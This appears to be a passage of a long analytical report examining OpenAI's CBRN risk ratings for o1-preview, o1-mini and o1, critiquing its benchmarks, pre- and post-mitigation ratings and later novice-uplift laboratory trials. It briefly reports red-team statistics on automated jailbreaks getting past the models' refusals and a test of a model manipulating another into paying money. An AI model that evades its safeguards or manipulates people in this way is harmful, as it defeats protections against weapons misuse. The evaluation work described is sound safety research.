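This is a better reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear tests than for leaving out chemical ones. Bengio and colleagues also saw a lower risk that AI would widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons, because the materials are so hard to get. But they were particularly concerned about chemical and biological weapons, because the materials are easier to obtain and information about them is widely available.

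The September card contains some findings on chemistry from the outside scientists. They worked with o1-preview without trying to trick it into misbehaving, and gave OpenAI written observations instead of scores. They found that the model could write plausible chemistry procedures but left out important safety information, including warnings about explosions and toxic by-products. OpenAI concluded that people should not rely on the model for physical tasks where safety is critical.

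Missing warnings are weak evidence that a model is useless for chemical weapons. Without them, a beginner could be injured or fail, but a trained chemist would already know many of the hazards, and the Medium definition covers trained people.

The scientists also found that o1-preview refused some requests for help with chemical weapons and answered others. They did not consider this a significant risk, because the model could not plan how to synthesize such a weapon. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the plausible procedures it wrote, though writing a procedure for a familiar reaction is easier than working out a route to a difficult product. OpenAI published no test that would resolve this. The scientists added that research was still needed on how well models perform dangerous chemical tasks when connected to chemistry software.

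Without tests of the other kinds of weapon, OpenAI had little basis for ruling out High for them.

### What OpenAI added in December

OpenAI filled some of these gaps when it released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. In the new system card, OpenAI renamed the biological section "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation" and added a separate section for radiological and nuclear threats. It again rated the model Medium for CBRN. Its explanation of the rating still mentioned only biological threats, in almost the same words as in September.

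The repeated tests gave similar results. Forty-six biologists compared the answers, and the pre-mitigation o1 beat the expert baseline 75 percent of the time on accuracy, 69 percent on understanding and 80 percent on ease of execution. Six biologists again used the model for a week. As in September, all six said it sped up their searches, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. OpenAI again published no scores for experts working with and without the model. It warned that its results were a lower bound on the risk, partly because people who use a model for weeks or months may learn to get more out of it than a short test can show.

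#### Novel threats

The most useful addition was a test of whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help create new chemical and biological threats. OpenAI had not described such a test in September. It hired experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, to design scenarios and rate the model's responses against the framework's thresholds. Of 34 scenarios, they rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High or Critical. They found that the model could bring together published research on modifying and creating threats, but gave no significant uplift over existing resources in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

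The 22 Medium ratings are hard to interpret, because the framework defines Medium by help with *known* threats and the scenarios were about novel ones. The experts may have used Medium for answers that were helpful but fell short of enabling a new threat. The absence of any High rating matters more, because it offers some support for OpenAI's earlier assumption that o1-preview did not enable experts to develop novel threats. o1 did about as well as o1-preview on the repeated biological tests. But the result came almost three months after the release of o1-preview and involved a different model.

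#### Radiological and nuclear threats

For radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government. They studied the framework's thresholds and took a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood them. Then they held free-form conversations with a pre-mitigation model to see whether it could help with weapons development, and rated each conversation. Additional experts reviewed any conversation initially rated High or above. The specialists initially rated four conversations High, but the review lowered each to Low or Medium. Of the 42 conversations, 32 were ultimately rated Low and 10 Medium.

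OpenAI nevertheless rated the post-mitigation o1 Low for this kind of threat, because the model refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating. OpenAI was stricter with the overall CBRN rating, which it kept at Medium after safeguards "to err on the side of caution", so the two ratings are not directly comparable.

OpenAI also used two multiple-choice tests written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the post-mitigation o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. The other had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge of radiological and nuclear topics. o1 scored 70 percent on this test, and OpenAI reported a significant improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview but little change from o1-preview to o1. OpenAI had therefore released o1-preview without publishing a test that would have shown its substantial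 gain in nuclear knowledge.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not assess some steps in weapons development because the new work used no classified information. It thought a full evaluation would require the US Department of Energy's involvement.

#### Which version of o1 OpenAI tested

There was soon a dispute over whether the December card's results described the model OpenAI had released. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi was struck that o1 often seemed to perform worse than o1-preview. He quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon said the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model, which did not follow instructions as well. According to Roon, the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

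thezvi thought this made matters worse, because OpenAI had used a weaker model to check whether a stronger one was safe to release. He also objected to relying on a lower bound, because anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs to know the most dangerous it could be. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive reply two days later.

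OpenAI's original card describes the model in the preparedness tests as "near-final" in only one sentence, and it presents the results under the name o1. On 19 December, OpenAI added to the web version that the preparedness tests and the work by outside testers had used the near-final checkpoint, while its own tests of harmful content and attempts to get round safeguards had used the version released on 5 December. So thezvi was right about the CBRN results but wrong to assume that the harmful-content tests had the same problem.

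OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same and the later training had made only small improvements in following instructions and formats. This is plausible for the model's knowledge of biology, which such training probably changes very little, but less convincing for test scores, which also depend on following instructions. In September, the final o1-preview had scored about eight points higher than the near-final version on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The argument also does not extend to the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December, which the card does not cover.

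*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the US standards agency NIST, describes joint tests by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes before the December release. OpenAI mentioned these tests in its system card but left out the results.

The dispute probably does not change o1's CBRN level, because small improvements in following instructions are unlikely to raise a model from Medium to High. Even thezvi wrote that he would be surprised if o1 were High in any category. He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium.

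## The claim that the models did not enable non-experts

OpenAI gave one reason for concluding that o1-preview and o1-mini did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. It wrote that creating such a threat requires "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot ...".

The models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills, but that does not rule out a High rating. A model rates High if it gives meaningfully improved assistance that enables someone with basic training to create a threat, and it does not have to replace anyone's skills to do so. A model could coach a beginner in a laboratory, much as a driving instructor coaches a learner, by explaining what a step should look like and working out why it failed.

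If being unable to do laboratory work by hand were enough to rule out a High rating, no chatbot could ever receive one. OpenAI has not applied its scale that way since. It later treated ChatGPT agent as High, although that product can't do laboratory work by hand.

OpenAI's argument is more convincing as a claim that o1-preview and o1-mini could not teach hands-on skills well enough for a novice to use them. A direct test would give novices a model and see whether they can do laboratory work that similar people cannot do without it. None of the six biological tests in the September card involved novices, although OpenAI had included novices in a written trial of GPT-4o a month earlier. For this part of the rating, OpenAI relied on tests that the models took alone.

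### The tests that stood in for laboratory work

Three of these tests were multiple-choice. Two of them, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, come from FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a collection of tests for biology research, and OpenAI used them as "an early indicator" of success in the wet lab. The third was the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI had made with Gryphon Scientific. For each question, OpenAI took the model's most common answer from 32 attempts.

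The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenAI published no expert scores. The two expert scores in the table are FutureHouse's, as reported in Luca Righetti's October 2024 critique.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-mini, pre- and post-mitigation | o1-preview, pre- and post-mitigation | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4 | 63.9 and 67.6 | 74.5 and 73.1 | About 79 |
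| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4 | 39.4 and 39.4 | 39.4 and 36.4 | About 60 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not published | 66.7 | 70.0 and 66.7 | 69.1 and 66.7 | Not published |

#### ProtocolQA

Each ProtocolQA question presents a laboratory procedure with an error or a missing detail, and the model has to choose the right correction. The o1-preview scores in the table are from a research version and a near-final version. The final o1-preview scored 81 percent, which OpenAI reported in the text but not in its chart.

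With 108 questions, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the gain over GPT-4o is probably real. The scores of the final o1-preview and the experts are too close to tell which is higher. The 74.5 percent score cannot come from a single complete run, because 80 correct answers would give 74.1 percent and 81 would give 75.0 percent. OpenAI may have averaged two runs or dropped a few questions.

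#### Cloning Scenarios

The Cloning Scenarios questions are about the results of experiments in which a biologist cuts, joins and copies DNA in several steps. On 33 questions, one version of o1-preview gave 13 correct answers (39.4 percent) and the other gave 12 (36.4 percent).

The standard error for 13 out of 33 is the square root of 0.394 × 0.606 / 33, or about 8.5 percentage points. This gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 23 to 56 percent. The model almost certainly did better than guessing, which would score about 20 percent, and probably did worse than experts. But the test is too small to show whether o1-preview was moderately better than GPT-4o.

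Four of the five model versions got exactly 13 questions right, which made Righetti wonder whether the measurement had gone wrong. If five equally able models answered independently, at least four would tie less than 1 percent of the time, but related models tend to get the same questions right, which makes a tie much more likely. Righetti also noted that the full test has 41 questions, more than OpenAI used. The difference is probably harmless, because FutureHouse released only 80 percent of LAB-Bench and kept the rest private to check whether models had seen the questions in training.

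#### Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting

This test is the closest of the three to OpenAI's claim, because it covers tacit knowledge. OpenAI wrote that o1-mini and the pre-mitigation o1-preview did "non-trivially" better than GPT-4o, but its figures do not support this. The pre-mitigation o1-preview was only 2.4 points ahead, and the post-mitigation versions of both models scored the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, but even with 500, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores at this level would be about three points.

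The lead disappears against an earlier GPT-4o result. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card, published in August, the model scored 69 percent on the company's tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting test, with ten attempts at each question instead of 32.

One explanation is that o1-preview had no more of this practical knowledge than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, and that would support OpenAI's conclusion. But the test may also have a ceiling, if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Two models could then get the same score even if one was much more useful in a laboratory. An expert score would have helped distinguish these explanations.

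#### Laboratory-assistant tasks on a computer

OpenAI also gave the models a computer and three tasks a laboratory assistant might do: use a biological software tool, find a published genetic sequence and order DNA. Each model had ten attempts at each task. OpenAI tried several kinds of supporting software, including a web-browsing system built by Ranger, a software-testing company.

The results depended heavily on the setup. Without Ranger's browser, the post-mitigation o1-preview found the sequence every time but never completed the order. With the browser, it never found the sequence and completed the order once. The post-mitigation o1-mini completed the order every time with the browser and never without it. Neither model completed the software task. The pre-mitigation versions failed every task, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, did best overall.

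OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate biological work of this kind. This is fair for the tasks as a whole, but the scores of zero are weak evidence of inability. The pre-mitigation o1-preview probably knew as much biology as the post-mitigation version, so it more likely failed to find the sequence because it worked poorly with the software. The tasks also have little to do with novices, who can search a database or fill in an order form themselves. The tasks are more relevant to the automated production that counts as Critical.

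### Righetti's objection

Righetti argued that a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. If a model fails a test that is easier than coaching a novice, it presumably can't coach one, but a model that fails a harder test might still coach well.

None of the three multiple-choice tests met both conditions. Righetti thought ProtocolQA was somewhat easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been good evidence of safety. But o1-preview did about as well as experts with internet access.

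o1-preview scored below the experts on Cloning Scenarios, but passing the test may be harder than helping a novice. According to Righetti, experts need specialised software for these questions and typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each. FutureHouse wrote the questions to find out whether models could assist professional researchers. Some CBRN threats also involve no cloning. Righetti disclosed that his employer, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, had paid for LAB-Bench.

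The tacit-knowledge test might have been suitable, but without an expert score, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 69 percent was a failure. Righetti pointed out that difficult multiple-choice tests often contain mistakes. In one popular test, only 43 percent of the virology questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar problems, a score of 69 percent might already match an expert's. An average can also hide that a model does very well on questions about one threat and badly on questions about another.

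Righetti also argued that the tests may have understated what a person could do with o1-preview. The model had to answer each cloning question in one go, while a novice could break the problem into parts and ask about them one at a time. It also lacked the software that experts use. He acknowledged that the evidence on software went against his argument. A month after the release, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models tools that included DNA software, and found no clear effect on their cloning scores.

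He also cited BioLP-bench, another test of the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which OpenAI did not report. GPT-4o scored 17 percent on it and o1-preview 36 percent, compared with an estimated 38 percent for experts. The test's author later cautioned that these experts were graduate students, and that one model could score twice as high as another on BioLP-bench even when their ProtocolQA scores were similar. The two tests are meant to measure similar abilities, so at least one probably does not measure what its name suggests.

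Righetti wrote that he could not tell from the published tests whether o1-preview was High risk, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could tell either.

His two conditions are strict, since several imperfect tests can together make a good case even if none is decisive. But the models would have to do badly on most of those tests, and o1-preview was clearly below experts on only one. If ProtocolQA was an early indicator of wet-lab success, as OpenAI described it, a score level with experts' was a warning sign.

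In an appendix to the September card, OpenAI reported that outside scientists who reviewed o1-preview found its laboratory procedures "comprehensive enough for novices". OpenAI did not explain how this fitted with its conclusion that the models did not enable non-experts. The scientists were predicting what a novice could follow, and OpenAI did not report that any novice had tried. They also found that o1-preview could not design DNA constructs without outside tools and made basic mistakes when it tried, which is consistent with its low cloning score.

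### What a written answer leaves out

The best reply to Righetti is that a perfect written answer does not show that a novice can do the work. Someone can follow a correct procedure and still contaminate the sample or fail to notice that the cells are dying. A novice may also not know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong. If these are the main obstacles for most people, a model could match experts on every written test without enabling any non-experts.

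This reply defends OpenAI's conclusion, but it makes the multiple-choice tests largely irrelevant. High scores would be no reason for alarm, and the conclusion would rest on a general belief about laboratory work that OpenAI could have held before testing the models. That belief may be right, but checking it requires watching novices in a laboratory.

On 10 July 2024, two months before the o1-preview release, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Experts and novices would carry out a safe procedure involving standard laboratory tasks, with help from GPT-4o's voice and vision features. OpenAI said that its written tests did not fully capture laboratory skills, because describing an analysis is much easier than performing it correctly on real samples.

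In announcing its study, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted that nobody had yet assessed whether models that handle images and sound could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat. The study was still in development when OpenAI released o1-preview, and the September card mentions it in one sentence, in the section on ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI therefore knew this test was missing, but it stated its conclusion about non-experts without qualification.

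### What became of the Los Alamos study

In July 2025, ten months after the release, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* reported that non-experts had used AI to learn how to engineer bacteria that produce insulin. It said the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills, for good or ill, but gave no figures.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published the figures that December in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). The study was a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. They had to put a gene into common laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT with the full o1. Everyone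 had up to two attempts.

| Outcome | o1 and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better on all three measures, but by no more than two people. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in o1's favour in about one study in four. For each of the other two measures, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in one study in two. Romero-Severson and colleagues described the results as consistent with an improvement in skills, and acknowledged that the study was too small for statistical significance.

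The result is also hard to apply to a novice working alone, because an expert briefly helped participants who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. Most of the internet-only group eventually finished the task, so it turned out to be too easy for measuring uplift. The researchers warned against taking that completion rate at face value, since participants had received help.

The AI group also used tools other than o1. The researchers encouraged its members to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that feature runs on an early version of o3, a later model than o1. The o1-preview that OpenAI released in September 2024 could not browse the web.

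The researchers first used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, as planned. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly fell back on text. It also kept producing instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Using o1 with deep research seemed to solve this, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

This study therefore could not confirm or refute OpenAI's claim. It showed that a laboratory trial was possible, but Romero-Severson and colleagues thought such trials take too long to repeat for every new model. They recommended running a few large trials to find where AI helps novices, then building quicker tests around those points.

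### Active Site's trial of 153 novices

A much larger trial followed two months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reported on 153 people who spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, and Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

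Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They are therefore a good match for the people with basic training described in OpenAI's definition of High. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well.

The AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Every participant worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant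 ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

#### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent. That difference was significant, though the researchers did not adjust for having tested several outcomes. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

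Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the range includes a slight harm and a more than twofold gain.

The models were least helpful with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials. People who used AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. This fits o1-preview's low score on Cloning Scenarios a year earlier.

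Both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less confident that it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is a reason to be careful with impressions like those OpenAI collected from six experts after a week with o1-preview.

#### How much the trial can rule out

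The trial was large for its kind, but so few participants completed the core tasks that it was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site concluded in its commentary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right. For the core tasks, the upper end of the statistical model's range was 2.35 times the internet group's success rate, which would mean that about one novice in six finished instead of one in fifteen. An increase of that size would matter to anyone worried about a large number of potential attackers, even though most of them would still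 fail.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers gave them simplified tasks separately, so the success rates are harder to apply to a complete project. But the trial may also have understated what AI can do. Participants could use the models only during sessions, after four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their estimate as a worst case.

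More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which complicates OpenAI's argument about hands-on skill. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five people in the group completed all three core tasks. Some novices can therefore acquire at least some of these skills in a few weeks using only videos and web pages. The low completion rate shows that the need for hands-on skill is a serious obstacle, but it does not stop everyone. The important question for the rating is how many more people get past it with a model's help.

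### Novices and experts on computer-based tests

Trials on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The novices with AI could use several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

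Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer tasks, and most completed only one. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices were 4.16 times more accurate overall with AI. This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the change in accuracy, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent.

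Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The table covers three of these four tests.

| Test | Novices with AI | Novices without AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7 | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 10.4 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | Not given | 32.5 |

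The percentage scores are low partly because participants had to pick out every correct statement in a list. The comparison with experts favours the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Only ten people took the written tests, so the results also depend heavily on who they were.

AI did not help on every task. On a long virology design problem, novices scored 53.4 percent with AI and 58.2 percent without it. The researchers thought this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

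On most of the tests, the best AI model did better alone than the novices did with AI, so the novices were evidently not getting everything they could from the models. This supports the reply to Righetti by showing that a model's own score can overstate how much it helps an inexperienced user, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

#### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known comparison between models and specialists. SecureBio built it from 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, including tacit knowledge and interpreting images. Experts usually answer only some of the questions. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the leading reasoning model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

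Models have improved since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that the Beam model scored 52 percent on the text-only questions, tied for third among 13 models. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the same questions.

These results make it hard to argue that models cannot have tacit knowledge in the sense of unwritten facts that experienced people know. A skill such as keeping cells sterile is different, because someone can know how it is done without being able to do it. OpenAI's argument about non-experts depended on such skills, but its tacit-knowledge test measured only knowledge of facts.

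Novices with AI beat experts on a virology test in one trial, but in another they were no more likely than novices without it to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks, even though the two trials used many of the same models. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write test questions in technical language, which gives a model exactly the information it needs. A novice in the laboratory has to notice a problem and describe it before a model can help.

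### What later results can show about o1-preview

None of these trials tested o1-preview, but results from later, stronger models can still support OpenAI's claim. If those models did not enable novices, o1-preview very probably did not either. A finding that they did would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because o1-preview might not have been capable enough to do the same.

Active Site's trial is therefore the best available support for OpenAI's conclusion. Its participants had eight weeks with several models that came out months after o1-preview. They could also upload photographs of their work, which o1-preview did not allow at its release. The trial found no large effect even under these conditions, so a large effect from o1-preview is unlikely. A modest effect remains possible, because the trial could not rule one out even for the stronger models.

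The computer-based results cannot be applied to o1-preview in the same way. Novices with o3 and its rivals may have beaten experts because those models were better than o1-preview, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group placed both models below High for biological and chemical capability under the revised framework of April 2025. That is consistent with the September rating but adds little independent support, because the same company made both judgements.

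OpenAI had none of these trial results in September 2024. Its conclusion about novices was probably correct, but its published tests did not establish it.

The trials also leave out the people for whom the hands-on-skill argument is weakest. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience in the main techniques, and the Los Alamos participants had no experience with them. Someone like the plant genetics technician already has many of the practical skills and mainly lacks specialist knowledge, the area where o1-preview's written answers were strongest.

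## Ratings before and after safeguards, and what was new compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI rated each September model twice in every category, once without the additional safety training and once with it. Under the framework, OpenAI uses the pre-mitigation rating, which measures what the model can do, to decide how much security it needs and how much its safeguards must achieve. The post-mitigation rating shows the "net output" of that work and determines whether OpenAI may release the model.

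Security measures depend on the pre-mitigation rating because safeguards may not work if the model is stolen. Someone who copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it outside OpenAI's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. Righetti pointed out in a footnote to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that limiting access to a model offers no protection once its weights have leaked, and that OpenAI had not discussed this risk for o1. He added that the chance of a leak leading to a terrorist attack might be very low.

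Ordinary users get the post-mitigation version. Besides refusals, the safeguards OpenAI had in mind included removing material from the training data and releasing a model only to trusted users. OpenAI expected these safeguards to lower the rating in most cases. In its sample scorecard, an imaginary model drops from Medium to Low for both persuasion and autonomy with safeguards.

### Why OpenAI kept the levels equal

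The Safety Advisory Group gave o1-preview and o1-mini each the same risk levels before and after safeguards. OpenAI's only explanation was the phrase "to err on the side of caution". There was a case for a lower CBRN level after safeguards, because the post-mitigation models consistently refused at certain stages of the long-form biological questions and so would not help an expert plan those stages of an attack.

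The argument against lowering a rating because a model refuses harmful requests is that people can often get around refusals. In OpenAI's results, o1-preview avoided an unsafe answer 93.4 percent of the time on a difficult set of requests for forbidden content, compared with 71.3 percent for GPT-4o. But when testers used automated methods to get around refusals, those methods failed only 44 percent of the time against o1-preview and 15 percent against o1-mini. The last two figures combine many kinds of harmful request, so the rate for biology could be higher or lower. They are still a good reason not to lower a rating because of refusals, especially for o1-mini.

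In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test safeguarded models for the "worst known case" too. But in September 2024 it did not report any attempt to get around the models' refusals on the long-form biological questions. By keeping the rating at Medium after safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group in effect assumed that a determined user could overcome the refusals, but it did not measure how often that would happen.

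OpenAI was less cautious about radiological and nuclear threats. In December it rated the full o1 Low for these after safeguards, because the model had refused the prompts that worried the specialists. The framework has no rule for when refusals are reliable enough to lower a risk rating.

### What the caution changed and what it hid

The group's cautious decision to keep the post-mitigation CBRN level at Medium did not affect the release, since OpenAI's rules allowed release at either Low or Medium. It probably did not affect the overall rating either, because persuasion would still have kept both models at Medium. Safety training had not weakened their arguments. On the test with forum posts, OpenAI put o1-preview at the 75.7th percentile of human persuasiveness before the training and the 81.8th after it, and o1-mini at the 68.4th before and the 69.5th after.

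OpenAI's caution changed the public label, because the company applied the Medium CBRN rating to the models available in ChatGPT as well as to unreleased research versions.

The Medium ratings before and after safeguards do not show how well the safeguards worked, because they would be the same whether the refusals blocked nearly all dangerous help or almost none. OpenAI did not specify which stages the models refused to help with or how often they refused, and it published no scores for the stages where they did answer.

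On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the post-mitigation o1-preview scored 2.4 points lower than the pre-mitigation version, and o1-mini scored 3.3 points lower. If the models had refused many of these questions, their scores would have fallen much further. The safeguards therefore seem to have blocked some long answers about biological threats while allowing most short ones. This may be sensible, since a complete procedure is more dangerous than a single fact. But the framework lists tacit knowledge as an example of help that can justify a Medium rating, so the refusals did not clearly remove the grounds for that rating.

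OpenAI disclosed more about how safeguards affected manipulation. In one test, a model played a con artist trying to persuade GPT-4o to hand over money, with 1,000 conversations for each version. The pre-mitigation o1-preview got a payment in 25.8 percent of them and the post-mitigation version in 11.6 percent. For o1-mini, the rate fell from 14.8 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI also gave the pre- and post-mitigation versions the same risk level for persuasion, even though safety training had lowered the success rate of both models, and by a much larger proportion for o1-mini.

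Similar figures for biology would have been useful. OpenAI could have published the share of long-form questions each version answered and the average accuracy of those answers, without revealing the questions.

### In what sense the rating was a first

OpenAI's risk scale was almost nine months old when o1-preview came out. In that time, the company seems to have published risk levels for only one other real model, GPT-4o, and released them in stages.

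When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it wrote only that the model did not score above Medium in any category, so each of the four ratings could have been Low or Medium. Between 24 and 26 July, it added a short scorecard, dated 8 May, to GPT-4o's web page. In it, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk Medium both before and after safeguards, but left out the ratings for individual categories, which it had promised in the framework.

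OpenAI then published the category levels on 8 August in GPT-4o's system card. It reported that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating the model before mitigations as borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in all other categories. Since the highest category sets the overall level, GPT-4o was Medium overall.

OpenAI set its persuasion thresholds before the test. GPT-4o's voice stayed below the threshold for Medium, while its text "marginally" crossed it. In the text test, OpenAI measured how much people's opinions on political topics changed after they read articles or talked to a chatbot. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons.

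| Date | What OpenAI published | CBRN level | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | Sample scorecard for an imaginary model | Low, as an illustration | Not given |
| 31 January 2024 | Trial of GPT-4 | Not given | Not given |
| 13 May 2024 | Release of GPT-4o | Not above Medium | Not given |
| Late July 2024 | Short scorecard for GPT-4o | Not given | Medium |
| 8 August 2024 | System card for GPT-4o | Low | Medium |
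| 12 September 2024 | System card for o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium | Medium |

The September rating was therefore the first Medium that OpenAI published for CBRN risk, and it applied to both o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI had given Medium ratings before, including an overall Medium, and had already given a model the same overall level before and after safeguards. The overall level was unchanged from GPT-4o.

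The rating was a first on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI did not rate its competitors' models, so the rating does not show that o1-preview was the first model from any company to give experts this much help.

In its later *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI treated the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in the biological and chemical domain, above the Medium rating it gave o1-preview and o1-mini.

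### Why GPT-4 did not look like a Medium model

OpenAI never assigned a CBRN risk level to its January 2024 trial of GPT-4. It saw no strong case for Medium because the gains in accuracy were small and not statistically significant (0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students).

The other measures were no more alarming. OpenAI found that answers were slightly more complete with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Part of this difference may come from the length of the model's answers, since people who use a search engine don't write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not make the tasks feel easier or save time. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average.

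The January result on time contrasts with September's, when all six experts in the week-long trial reported that o1-preview had sped up their searches. But OpenAI timed the participants in January and asked for their impressions in September, so the two results can't show how much more time o1-preview saved than GPT-4 did.

#### The dispute over statistical significance

Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics had objected to how OpenAI decided which gains in the GPT-4 trial were statistically significant. OpenAI had compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students. With so many comparisons, chance alone will produce a few apparent gains. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of comparisons.

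OpenAI did not say how many comparisons it counted. If it counted all 50, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would fall to 0.05/50 = 0.001. With 25 people in each half of a group, a gain would have to be nearly twice as large to count as significant.

This is reasonable for deciding which of 50 separate results to believe, but too strict for deciding whether GPT-4 improved accuracy overall. OpenAI acknowledged that the gain would have been significant if that had been the only question tested. The lack of significance is therefore a poor reason to think that GPT-4 gave experts no help. The gain of 0.88 points, less than a tenth of the scale, is a better reason to think it gave them little.

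The scoring may also have hidden some help. Walsh noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with a nearly complete plan could score about the same as someone with nothing. OpenAI scored it this way because failing a basic step would make the later steps impossible. This method makes sense for measuring whether a plan would work, but it is less sensitive to partial improvements.

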